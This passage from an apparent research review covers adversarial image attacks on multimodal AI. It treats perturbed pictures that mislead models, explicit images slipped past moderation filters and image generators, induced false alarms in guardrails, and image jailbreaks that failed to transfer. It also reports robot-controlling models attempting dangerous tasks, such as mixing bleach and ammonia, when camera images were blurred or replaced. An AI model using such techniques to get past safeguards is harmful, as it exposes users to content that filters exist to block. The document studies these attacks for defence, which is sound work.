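They then repeated the test with a *New York Times* report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, whose name is in the text. This time GPT-5.4 and Claude did not decline, and both named Musk in every attempt, as did Grok, Qwen and Gemini. Only Llama gave the right name. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the earlier refusals had to do with the crime in the first article. If so, GPT-5.4 and Claude don't follow a fixed rule against naming people, and leaving them out of the test with 90 images doesn't mean they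 are immune. Two articles are too few to show how often they would give a wrong name.

### Reversed product recommendations

Unlike the tests with photographs and faces, the shopping experiments include a comparison with unaltered pictures. Zhang and colleagues first showed the models unaltered pictures of a $50 entry-level watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock, and every model recommended the Casio. After they altered the picture of the cheap watch so that it resembled a $10,000 luxury watch to the models, every model recommended the cheap one. The alteration clearly caused the change, although the test covers only one pair of watches.

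A seller could use the same technique against a rival. All six models chose an Apple Watch at $400 over a Samsung watch at $280 until Zhang and colleagues altered the Apple picture to resemble a toy. They report in one place that most models then switched to the Samsung and in another that all did. A fainter perturbation than usual was enough. This attack seems harder to carry out, because a seller doesn't normally control the pictures in a competitor's listing.

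An imprecise misreading may be enough here, since a model comparing two watches only has to misread one as finer than the other. In another example, Grok preferred worn-out shoes to new ones after an alteration made the old pair resemble a famous brand. Its answer mentioned that brand's styling, which might have made an attentive buyer suspicious.

Zhang and colleagues ran a test closer to real shopping with ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent that can act on web pages for its user. They gave Atlas a screenshot of Amazon's top results for "smart watch", in which they had replaced one product's picture with an altered picture of a candy watch. Atlas recommended that product and called it "more premium" than the others. Because the test used a screenshot and asked only for advice, it doesn't show whether an altered picture would survive Amazon's own processing or whether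 the agent would go on to buy the watch.

### Whether a simpler trick would do

Critics of research on adversarial examples have long asked why an attacker would bother computing a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues concede that in many earlier scenarios an attacker could have used a cruder method, such as putting a sticker on a physical object. The objection applies to false verdicts too, since chatbots often misjudge pictures and videos that nobody has perturbed.

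Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), also of NewsGuard, showed three chatbots unwatermarked videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Grok failed to recognize them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), Grok repeatedly defended a doctored photograph of a White House dinner for Xi Jinping as authentic in September 2026, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found 39 major errors by chatbots in five months. In one case, most of the models it asked accepted an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real.

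Chatbots also make mistakes about authentic pictures. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked seven chatbots about ten photographs by professional photojournalists. All seven failed to identify correctly where the photographs came from (RNZ, 2025). ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that when people on X asked Grok about wartime pictures during the 2026 war in Iran, it sometimes missed manipulated material but did better in cases where it could cite professional fact-checkers. Renault and colleagues found that, on a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. An attacker could often get a wrong verdict from Grok without altering an image.

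Zhang and colleagues reply that perturbations remove the user's warning sign. A doctored photograph or generated video is itself false, and a doubtful viewer can study it, search for the original or ask someone who was there. A perturbed image is essentially genuine, so the user finds nothing wrong with it and has no sign that the model is answering as if it had been shown a different picture.

The strength of this reply depends on what the user already knows. Most people know that the September 11 attacks happened, and most would notice the mistake if Grok identified a photograph of Beyoncé as Taylor Swift. Famous events and faces are convenient for researchers because the right answer is beyond dispute, but that also makes them poor material for deception. Users would be more likely to believe a false name for a face they do not recognize. They may also have some warning, since Zhang and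 colleagues acknowledge that attentive users could notice some of their perturbations, though they did not test how many people do.

The reply is stronger for medicines. Someone can falsely claim in a post that a dangerous drug is safe, but a cautious reader may check by asking an assistant about the picture in the post. An altered picture can make the assistant support the false claim. Chatbots' ordinary mistakes are of little use to the attacker, who can't choose which drug they get wrong or whether the mistake makes it seem safer or more dangerous.

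The reason to perturb an image is strongest in shopping. A dishonest seller could post an unperturbed photograph of a luxury watch, but buyers would see that they had received something else, and the platform would have proof of fraud. If sellers instead perturb a photograph of the cheap watch they ship, people still see the cheap watch, so a buyer who complains about the recommendation has received exactly what the photograph showed.

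## Refusals and moderation filters that depend on what the model sees

The kind of misreading that reverses a shopping recommendation can also let a forbidden picture through a filter. Zhang and colleagues tested this on closed image generators and produced the clearest published case of an indirect jailbreak. The generators stopped refusing because they misread the pictures, even though their safety training was intact.

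### Explicit pictures that the filters rated neutral

The test began with ten sexually explicit images. Two commercial detection services, NSFW Check and Nyckel, flagged all ten, with average confidences of 99.5% and 98.4%. Image generators from xAI, OpenAI and Google refused to edit any of them, citing their content policies.

Zhang and colleagues then made ten altered versions of each image, 100 in all, and repeated the same request. They altered half toward one kind of harmless picture and half toward another. The table shows how many requests each generator accepted.

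| Image generator | First 50 versions | Second 50 versions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-Imagine-Image-Pro (xAI) | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| GPT 5.4 Image 2 (OpenAI) | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview (Google) | 94% | 70% | 82% |

After the alteration, the two detectors no longer flagged the images and instead rated them neutral, with average confidences of 91.8% and 90.7%. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether one altered image was suitable for social media, it approved the image and called it wholesome.

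Unlike the test with photographs of historical events, this one includes results for the unaltered pictures. All three generators refused all ten, so the alteration clearly made the difference. The test doesn't include an equally strong alteration that pushes the image toward nothing in particular, so some of the acceptances might come from generators that cope badly with noisy pictures. But noise alone would have affected both halves of the test about equally. Google's generator accepted 47 of the first 50 versions and only 35 of the second 50, so what the researchers altered the images toward evidently mattered.

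Ten versions of the same picture probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of images. If each original counted only once, the 95% range for Google's 82% would be 51% to 95%. Still, with ten versions per original, Google's 82 acceptances must include at least nine of the ten originals, and the xAI and OpenAI totals must include all ten, so a few easy pictures can't explain the result. Someone willing to try several versions could therefore have gotten at least nine of the ten pictures past each of the three generators.

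The percentages are for accepted requests, and a generator could accept a request and then draw something harmless. Zhang and colleagues report that the generated pictures kept the explicit content, but they don't say how many they checked.

A person who only wants a forbidden picture hardly needs this attack, because anyone can download an open image generator and run it without a filter. The result for the two detectors may matter more, because a platform that screened uploads with either one would have let the altered images through, and its users would have seen the original content. Running both would not have helped, since the same images misled both.

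### Public figures and a rule with exceptions

Google's generator refuses to make new pictures of public figures from their photographs. To test this rule, Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of each of ten public figures in ten ways. The generator refused all ten original photographs but accepted 86 of the 100 altered versions.

The other test concerned a rule in xAI's generator that allows a certain kind of edit for some people but not others. The social network X had tightened its moderation after Grok generated millions of deepfakes, or fabricated pictures of real people, in late 2025. The test used only pictures of AI-generated people, again with 100 altered versions of ten originals. The generator refused every original but accepted 81 of the altered versions.

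In both tests the researchers also submitted the harmless pictures that the altered images were meant to resemble, and the generators accepted all of them. This fits the idea that a model treats an altered image like a genuine picture of whatever it takes the image to show. If the misreading had worked every time, the generators should have accepted all the altered images too. The 14 and 19 requests they did not accept are presumably cases in which the misreading failed or was only partial.

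The 86% also fits the earlier celebrity-naming test, in which Google's assistant model failed to identify the true person in 84.4% of the altered photographs. To get around a rule about public figures, an attacker only has to keep the model from recognizing the person. But the two figures come from different Google models, and only six of the ten people appear in both tests, so the close match may be partly luck.

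Zhang and colleagues think their attack works especially well against rules with exceptions, because the generator already performs the edit for permitted subjects. Their figures don't show that such rules are easier to get around. The same xAI generator accepted 92% of the altered explicit images, which its policy forbids regardless of who is shown, and 81% of the images used to test the narrower rule.

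For these two tests, the researchers checked a random 15% of the generated pictures by eye, about a dozen per test. In the xAI test, the pictures they checked showed the original person. In the Google test, they estimate that most of the generated pictures showed the public figure exactly, while the others had altered features and only resembled the figure. The share of attempts that produced an exact likeness is therefore lower than 86%, but a dozen pictures are too few to tell by how much.

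The researchers reported their findings to xAI on February 3, 2026, and offered to delay publication by two months, but received no response. OpenAI has released a newer image model since these tests, so the figures describe the generators as they were in the first half of 2026.

### Why the original subject reappears

A generator that mistakes a forbidden picture for a harmless one can still draw the forbidden one. Zhang and colleagues explain that the decision whether to draw seems to follow the misreading, while the generator copies the visible picture. They infer this only from the pictures they sent and got back.

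The tests support both parts of this account. The generators refused the original images, accepted genuinely harmless ones, and mostly accepted the altered ones, so their decisions depended on the misreading. The finished pictures showed the original subjects, as far as anyone checked.

Some of the misreading apparently affects the image generator too. In the Google test, the generator reproduced the same public figure exactly in some pictures and only roughly in others, depending on which harmless picture the researchers had altered the photograph toward. That choice should have made no difference if the generator worked only from the visible photograph.

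Another demonstration supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave Grok an image that contained no photograph, only a perturbation that open encoders matched to a short phrase. Grok generated a realistic picture of what the phrase described. However, a person can also make out a figure and fragments of the words in the image, so Grok may have been working from visible content here too.

A rival explanation is that these systems form a single, blended representation of an altered image, which might seem harmless enough to pass and still contain enough of the original to reproduce it. This would also explain why some of the likenesses were imperfect. If the refusal decision and the generator instead use different information, it might help for developers to base the decision on the information the generator copies. That change would achieve nothing if both already use the same blended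 representation.

### Harmful words that filters overlook

Some harmful pictures get past closed models without any computed perturbation. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) created more than 4,500 posts in which part of the picture forms a word (*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*). Each post seems innocent until the reader notices the word, which changes the post's meaning, for example into an encouragement of suicide.

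The hardest pictures were those in which the scenery suggested the letters. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the word in 0.3% of these pictures, and Grok 4 in 1.0%. Four people who knew to look for a word found it in 95.75%. People without that warning judged such posts harmful 64% to 71% of the time, depending on whether they used a computer or a phone, compared with 7.9% for Gemini and 6.3% for Grok. The models did much better when objects such as seashells spelled out the word, with the three closed models reading it in 84% to 91% of pictures.

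Training can largely close this gap, at least for pictures of the same kind. After the researchers trained the vision encoder of a small open Qwen model on some of their pictures, the model's success rate on the scenery words rose from 0.5% to 89.3%. The closed models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may already do better.

Camouflaged words and perturbed images both expose a platform's users to harmful content that its filter missed. But camouflage works only for messages that someone can build into a scene. A perturbation can disguise an existing picture that the filter would otherwise flag with near certainty, as the two detectors did with the explicit images.

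### Harmless pictures that set off a filter

A filter can also make the opposite mistake and block something harmless. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied how an attacker could cause such false alarms on purpose. The attacker might spread altered photographs of landscapes or pets online, and a service would later reject people's ordinary requests containing those photographs as violations of its rules.

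The study concerns guardrails, separate models that screen a request before it reaches the main model. The researchers tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. All four have openly available weights, and the researchers used full access to each guardrail to compute the perturbations against it. They mention OpenAI's moderation service as an example of a commercial guardrail but did not test it.

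They started with 200 everyday photographs from two public collections. An attacker wouldn't know what people will ask about a picture, so they tested each altered photograph with ten plausible requests that were not used to compute the perturbation. The guardrails flagged almost none of the unaltered photographs. Depending on the guardrail and the collection, the guardrails flagged the altered ones in 75.6% to 85.9% of cases at the stronger of two settings and 70.4% to 80.6% at the weaker.

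The attacker could also influence the reason for the rejection. In tests, two of the guardrails put between 76.7% and 80.6% of the altered photographs in a category the researchers had chosen, such as violent crime. If a service penalizes repeated violations, a person whose holiday picture triggered that label might be penalized as well as having the request rejected. Shi and colleagues also expect that people will lose trust in a filter that keeps raising false alarms and may switch it off, but they did not study users' reactions.

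These perturbations barely transferred. Photographs altered for one guardrail succeeded against the other three between 0.7% and 3.7% of the time. The researchers attribute this to differences between the guardrails' vision encoders and point out that it might suit an attacker who wants to disrupt a competitor's service but not their own. It also means that the study provides no evidence of false alarms in closed filters, since an attacker can't compute a perturbation directly on a model whose weights are secret. Closed filters may still be vulnerable, because the perturbations that hid explicit images did transfer to two closed detectors. It remains open whether closed filters are any harder to mislead into flagging harmless images.

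Simple image processing gave limited protection. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, at the weaker setting, JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%. A smoothing filter, the most effective of three methods, lowered it to 61.4%. The researchers describe the altered photographs as indistinguishable from the originals, based on their own inspection and a computed similarity measure. They didn't ask other people to compare the pictures.

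### Robots with blurred or replaced camera images

When a model controls a robot, its refusals depend more directly on what it sees. The robot's arm handles the real object even if the model has misidentified it, so the mistake can have physical consequences without anyone believing the model's answer.

Models often misread robot camera images even without interference. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) comes from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Robocurve, which develops tests for AI-controlled robots. The researchers gave seven recent models harmful or hazardous instructions. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 19% when they controlled a simulated robot from camera images by directing the position of its grippers. In 612 similar trials on a real robot, six of the models refused 18% of the time.

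In the records of the real trials, models most often went ahead because they had misidentified an object and never noticed the danger. GPT-6 Sol, for example, did not recognize a baby doll as a doll or even as human in shape. Claude Fable 5.1, however, read the labels on bottles of bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour the two together in 18 of those 21, which better image recognition alone would not have prevented.

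Claude models had similar trouble in a simulated household. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that models that behaved well in written scenarios often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a robot in the same situations. In one scenario, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figure does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

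In the autumn of 2026, Robocurve's RoboSpoof study changed what a robot's cameras showed. The figures here come from a press account on the Russian security site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026), *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*. Five closed models took turns controlling a real two-armed robot with three cameras: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. The robot received five tasks it should have refused, such as stabbing a baby doll or pouring someone a drink from a bottle labeled as bleach.

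The experimenters divided the 900 trials equally among three conditions. With clear images, the models attempted the dangerous task in 81 of 300 trials, or 27%. With blurred images, they attempted it in 263, or 88%. In the third condition, the experimenters replaced the dangerous objects and labels in the camera images with harmless ones while the real objects stayed in place, and the models attempted the task in 291 trials, or 97%.

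Neither manipulation causes the kind of misperception that a perturbation does. The model read the replaced images correctly, and a person would have seen the same harmless objects in them. Replacing the images is close to a real version of the perception oracle, the imagined attacker with full control over what a model sees. The result shows that refusals almost disappear when the deception is perfect, but not that anyone could achieve such deception with a subtle perturbation of a robot's camera images.

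Replacing the images led to 210 more dangerous attempts than clear images did, and blurring alone led to 182 more. Blurring therefore accounts for most of the increase, even though it doesn't make an object look like anything in particular. If Robocurve had compared only clear and replaced images, the whole increase would have looked like the result of deception. The filter tests by Zhang and colleagues have no condition like the blurred one, which makes the difference between the two halves of their test particularly useful.

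The models evidently needed to see a sign of danger before they would refuse, and they did not treat poor visibility as a reason to stop. In the earlier robot study, uncertainty did sometimes lead to a refusal. Of the 69 refusals to stab the doll that came before the robot moved, 35 rested on the possibility that it was a real infant. But in those cases the model had seen enough to suspect a child, while a blurred image may give it no reason for suspicion.

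Gemini 4 Argon attempted the dangerous task in 45% of the blurred trials, while the other four models did so in 97% to 100%. Gemini's rate rose to 85% when the images were replaced instead of blurred, because its caution helped only with unclear pictures.

These percentages measure how often the models made an attempt, as judged by a separate AI model. The experimenters did not check where the objects ended up. Nobody was at risk, because the containers were empty and the electrical equipment had no power. The 27% for clear images depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The earlier study included dangers that are harder to recognize, such as a can of compressed air on a burner, and its models refused far less often even though nobody had interfered with the cameras.

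A dirty lens or bad lighting could blur a robot's view by accident. An attacker would need control of the video feed to replace the images, and someone with that much access might be able to command the robot's arms directly.

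## Image jailbreaks that failed to transfer

In the filter tests by Zhang and colleagues, the generators' safety training worked as intended, but they misread the altered pictures and so applied it to the wrong content. Other researchers attack the safety training directly by computing an image that a user can upload with a forbidden request to make the model answer instead of refusing. This attack doesn't depend on what the model sees in the image, which may look like noise to a person.

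In 2024, researchers had good reasons to expect image jailbreaks to work on closed models. They had already used such images to jailbreak open multimodal models whose internals they could inspect. Images that mislead one classifier often mislead others. And in 2023, strings of text that researchers had computed on open language models also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. If image jailbreaks had transferred that well, anyone could have downloaded a single picture and used it to stop a commercial assistant from refusing harmful requests.

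### Tests on more than 40 open models

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this expectation on more than 40 open models. They mainly used Prismatic, a family of research models that combine different vision encoders with different language models, so they could check whether an image transferred more easily between models that shared a component.

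They computed each image to work with many different harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored the answers for being both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions, so an answer that was only rude would score low.

Every image jailbroke the model it was computed on, but images computed on a single model had little or no effect on other models. This was true even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had gone through safety training.

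Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the usual remedy for poor transfer, which is to compute each image against several surrogate models at once. They used three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but none outside it. Computing an image for eight models took about as many steps as computing one for a single model.

They then tested transfer between nearly identical models, where it should be easiest. Four models had the same vision encoder, language model and starting values in the layer connecting the two, and differed only in that three had received extra training data. An image computed on the first model raised the harmfulness scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model.

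The attack weakened even when the target was the same model trained longer on the same data. Schaeffer and colleagues computed an image on a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later versions of that model. On the version that had gone through the data three times, the image produced a score of about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

Images transferred strongly only when they were optimized on eight close relatives of the target model. The harmfulness score then came close to the maximum for every target but one. No image transferred to that target, which differed from its relatives in having an extra first stage of training for the connecting layer alone.

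Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) found much the same in models with a different design. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* studied Meta's open Chameleon models, which convert pictures into units like those they use for text and learn from both from the start. The team needed a modified copy of the smaller Chameleon model to compute the images. One of their two kinds of image stopped working on the original model. The other worked on 47.5% of requests there, down from 71.3% on the modified copy, so it is the fairer test of transfer.

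This second kind of image never worked on the larger Chameleon model. On LLaVA-1.6, an open model with a separate vision encoder, it succeeded on 10.0% of the 80 test requests, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one request. Text jailbreaks reached 41.3% on LLaVA, so the model was not simply hard to jailbreak. The larger Chameleon model may have been hard to jailbreak, since it refused almost everything and text jailbreaks reached at most 6.3% on it.

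### Why this is weak evidence about closed models

Neither team tried its images on a closed model. If an image can't transfer between two open models that share an encoder, it seems unlikely to transfer to a commercial model of unknown design. But this argument is indirect and could fail in several ways.

The teams may not have found the best images. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they don't claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, and they say another way of computing the images might have led to very different findings. However many attempts fail, a single image that transferred would show that such jailbreaks are possible.

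Outsiders also don't know how closely a given closed model is related to the open ones. The results for near-identical models show that an image can transfer when the relationship is close enough. But Schaeffer and colleagues had no precise definition of "highly similar", so even someone with full information about a closed model could not have said in advance whether it was similar enough for an image to transfer.

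Closed models also come with safeguards that the open models in these tests lacked, such as input and output filters. These safeguards might stop an image that would have worked on the model alone, so a test on a commercial product measures the safeguards as well as the model.

### Two networks that agree on everything

A year later, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) offered an explanation for these failures. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still arrange information differently inside. They are like two maps of the same town, one with north at the top and the other with east. "Go to the station" leads to the same place on both maps, but "move two centimeters up" leads to different places.

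The mathematical version starts with a simple network. It turns an input *x* into a list of *H* numbers, φ(*x*), which is its internal representation. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

A second network uses the same representation after an invertible transformation *Q*, such as a rotation, and adjusts its weights to match:

φ̃(*x*) = *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and *w̃* = *Q*ᵀ*w*

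The two changes cancel out, so both networks compute the same function:

*w̃* · φ̃(*x*) = *w* · *QQ*⁻¹φ(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

If an attacker changes the input, the change affects both networks identically, because they give the same output for every input. Gupta and colleagues call this a data-space attack, and in this idealized setting it transfers perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker instead adds a disturbance δ directly to the internal representation. The output of the first network changes by *w* · δ. The output of the second changes by *w̃* · δ, which equals *w* · (*Q*δ). The attack therefore has the same effect on both networks only if

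*w* · (*Q*δ) = *w* · δ

The transformation must not change how hard the disturbance pushes in the direction of *w*. This is true for every possible disturbance only if the transformation leaves *w* itself unchanged (*Q*ᵀ*w* = *w*).

For a given size of disturbance, the attack that raises the first network's output most points in the same direction as *w*. If *Q* is a rotation, the share of this attack's effect that carries over to the second network is

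*R* = *w* · (*Qw*) / ‖*w*‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between *w* and its rotated version.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the first network has weights (1, 0) and represents a picture as (3, 4), so its output is 3. Adding the disturbance (1, 0) changes the representation to (4, 4) and raises the output to 4. The table shows how the same disturbance affects a second network whose representation is rotated by 0, 60 or 90 degrees.

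| Rotation | Representation of the picture | Weights | Output before | Output after | Effect carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | 3 | 4 | 100% |
| 60° | (4.96, −0.60) | (0.50, −0.87) | 3 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 90° | (4, −3) | (0, −1) | 3 | 3 | 0% |

Before the attack, all three versions give the same output as the first network. After a 90-degree rotation, the disturbance changes only a number that has zero weight in the second network. With a rotation of more than 90 degrees, the attack would lower the output instead of raising it.

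In two dimensions, a random rotation still preserves about 64% of the effect on average, ignoring whether it has the right sign. Real networks have far more dimensions, and in a space with many dimensions two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. For large *H*, the average size of the carried-over effect is approximately

√(2 / (π*H*))

The smaller Chameleon model represents each unit of an image with 4,096 numbers. By the formula, with *H* = 4,096, only about 1.25% of the effect carries over, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way. Gupta and colleagues also derive a formula for the chance of a larger effect. By their formula, the chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over in 4,096 dimensions is less than three in a billion.

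### How well real models fit the theory

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that independently trained networks don't compute exactly the same function and differ by more than a random rotation. So the researchers also ran experiments on real networks.

They first trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Pixel attacks computed on one classifier worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Attacks on the internal layers mostly failed to transfer. Those on the first layer transferred best, possibly because the networks had diverged least there.

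Internal attacks on language models failed to transfer between models developed by different teams, but they transferred well among 13 versions of a single Llama model with different amounts and kinds of additional training. Gupta and colleagues measured how closely the directions of two models' representations matched, on a scale where 1 means they are identical. The Llama versions scored above 0.9 with each other, while independently developed models scored below 0.05. These results match the theory's prediction, though the researchers caution that their internal attacks on language models were erratic even on the models used to compute them.

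They then returned to the Prismatic models, where image jailbreaks had failed to transfer from one model to another. They think a language model with an attached encoder treats text as its real input, while an image acts more like a disturbance of its internal values, which they compare to a brain implant. Text jailbreaks did transfer between these models, succeeding up to 100% of the time on some but never working on others.

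Image jailbreaks seem to lose their effect at the connecting layer. Just after that layer, no two of the models that Gupta and colleagues could compare represented pictures similarly. When they skipped the encoder and the connecting layer and computed a disturbance for the language model alone, it transferred. This fits the earlier result that training the connecting layer differently was enough to block transfer between otherwise near-identical models. However, the attack on the language model alone requires access to the model's internal values, so nobody can carry it out by uploading a picture.

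### Why misperception transfers anyway

Images that cause misperception do transfer between models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports a method that succeeded in 77.1% of attempts on average across ten closed models. The theory doesn't account for this. These images pass through an encoder and a connecting layer, just as jailbreak images do, so they shouldn't transfer either if every image acts as an internal disturbance. The difference between the two kinds of attack must therefore come from something other than the route they take into the model.

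One explanation, which Zhang and colleagues adopt from earlier work, is that shared low-level features cause the effect. Their own results confirm that misperception transfers, but they did not test why. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found differences among ten encoders, which count against a simple version of this explanation.

Shared features are also not enough to make every attack transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues tested some models that had the same vision encoder, and jailbreak images still failed to transfer between them. The effect of a jailbreak image must therefore depend on parts of the model after the encoder. To make a model mistake a panda for a dog, by contrast, an attacker only has to mislead the encoder.

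A second explanation is that the models' representations are similar enough for an attack to transfer. Nie and colleagues tested this with 1,000 captioned pictures. They compared open CLIP encoders, which are common surrogates, with the vision encoders of two open multimodal models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and found similarities across several of the later layers. This is direct evidence about vision, but it covers only two target models, both open. LLaVA was also built on CLIP, which accounts for some of the similarity.

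The evidence that similarity matters is stronger for text jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open language models. When two models had very similar representations, jailbreaks that were strong on one consistently tended to work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs showed the same pattern, so similarity may not be necessary. The researchers then trained several models to imitate the harmless answers of others. This made their representations more similar, and jailbreaks computed on the imitators became more effective against the originals. This result is more than a correlation because the researchers increased the similarity themselves, but the experiments didn't involve images.

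Both studies measured similarity by comparing which inputs a model places close together. Rotating a whole space leaves every distance in it the same, so these measures ignore rotation. They may still be the right kind of measure for misperception, even though rotation is what prevents transfer in the theory.

An attacker who wants a model to mistake a panda for a dog alters the picture so that the image encoder places it among pictures of dogs. If a second model's encoder arranges images the same way but rotated, it will also place the altered panda among dogs. The language model attached to that encoder has learned to interpret that region as dogs, wherever it is, so the attack also works on the second model.

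A jailbreak image is built to produce whatever internal values make one particular language model comply. Those values needn't correspond to any ordinary picture, so nothing in another model's training would make it respond to them in the same way. This account combines the equations of Gupta and colleagues with the results on shared encoders. It would explain why both kinds of attack can work through the same image but transfer so differently, though nobody has tested it inside a closed model.

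The account also fits the filter tests on closed image generators, where images that ended a refusal by causing a misreading did transfer.

A third explanation is that a jailbreak is harder to achieve than a misread image. Many different descriptions count as a match for a target picture, especially at a lenient threshold. A jailbreak has to produce a useful answer to a specific forbidden request, which safety training teaches the model to refuse, while no comparable training discourages it from describing an ordinary subject such as a dog.

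Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They compared jailbreak images computed to produce an exact wording with images computed to produce anything of similar meaning. On open models other than the one used to compute the images, the looser goal raised the average success rate from 55.8% to 71.8% on one set of requests and from 40.2% to 57.6% on another. *FORCE* (2025) gives a related reason for earlier failures: the images depended so heavily on details of one model that even minor changes to its internal values could undo their effect.

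Looser goals also succeed more often in attacks on closed models' perception. Hiding a celebrity's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. But the stricter goal still succeeded in 22% to 54% of attempts, while jailbreak images barely transferred between open models. The looseness of the goal probably explains part of the gap between the two kinds of attack, but not all of it.

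Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that the jailbreaks may also have failed to transfer because there are so many possible images. The text jailbreaks of 2023 were chosen from roughly 10^100 strings, whereas an image of the size used in their experiments can take about 10^2,000,000 forms. With so many options, it is easy to find an image that exploits the quirks of one model, or of eight. This fits their observation that eight models were no harder to jailbreak than one.

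The number of possible images can't by itself explain why attacks that cause misperception transfer and image jailbreaks don't, because an attacker has similar freedom in choosing pixel values for both. Even if each color value in an image that causes misperception could take only two levels, there would still be more than 10^236,000 possibilities.

### Later results on closed models

Since 2024, researchers have reported some success with image jailbreaks on closed models. Cui and colleagues tested their method, UltraBreak, on GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. On average the models gave harmful answers to 32.26% of requests with the attack and 20.00% without it.

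This is a modest gain on small models that are no longer current, and the researchers had left out the most harmful requests. The percentages suggest about 50 requests per model, which would make the gain on each model only five to seven additional answers. The attack also changed the wording of the request, and the main results include no test of the new wording without the image on closed models. Cui and colleagues did run such a test on open models, where the text alone raised the average success rate on one set of requests from about 6% to 25%, mostly because of a single model. The new wording could also explain some of the gain on closed models.

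FORCE also reports better transfer to closed models than earlier image jailbreaks. The failures of 2024 may therefore be due more to the methods of that time than to a general limit of image jailbreaks. Still, there is much less evidence that such images work on closed models than there is for misperception.

### From two open models to a "skeleton key"

Jailbreak images transfer so poorly that a study's results may not apply to models it didn't test. In *JaiLIP*, Mia and Amini (2025) altered images so that two open models, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, produced more harmful text. They had full access to both models and report no tests of transfer or of closed models.

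On BLIP-2, the share of harmful responses rose from 33.7% with an unaltered image to 69.2% with an altered one. On MiniGPT-4, it rose from 28.0% to 66.4%. Both models often produced such text even without an attack. "Harmful" here means offensive language, which an automated tool rated. Profanity was by far the most common specific type, and few of the responses would have helped anyone commit a crime.

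In a smaller test that was closer to an ordinary jailbreak, Mia and Amini asked the models 150 questions about transportation and had GPT-5 judge the answers. Altering the image raised the share it rated harmful from 30.00% to 75.33% on BLIP-2 and from 46.67% to 84.67% on MiniGPT-4. In the example they print, a user asks BLIP-2 how to roll through stop signs without being caught on camera. With an unaltered image, the model only repeats the request. With the altered one, it answers with several steps, but one of them is to "come to a complete stop", as the sign requires.

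Mia and Amini conclude that their results show image-based jailbreaks are a practical risk. They call the changes to the images imperceptible, although the altered image scored only 0.474 on a standard measure of structural similarity, on which identical images score 1.

Their university then presented the work to a wider audience. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, opens with a picture of a panda that can act as a "skeleton key" to "your business's AI agent". The article describes the vulnerable systems as the kind of small models that businesses use for accounting or customer service, and the example about traffic rules becomes detailed instructions for running a light without getting a ticket. It names BLIP-2 and mentions that open-source or lightly protected systems are at risk. But the term "skeleton key" suggests that one image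 can unlock many different models, and the article doesn't mention that the researchers computed the images on the same models they attacked.

The warning is reasonable for a business that runs an openly available model without changing it. An attacker could download the same model, use it to compute a jailbreak image and send that image to the business. If the business has trained the model further, the image may lose much of its effect, as images did on the near-identical models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. An attacker would need an image that transfers to target a business that uses a closed commercial assistant, and the JaiLIP results provide no evidence that JaiLIP images would transfer.

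## Hidden commands, reported successes and a stricter test

Unlike a jailbreak image, which serves the user who uploads it, a command hidden in a picture serves someone other than the user. This kind of prompt injection works on a closed model only if the model perceives a command that the user has not noticed and then acts on it, instead of treating it as part of the picture's content.

### Image hijacks on an open model

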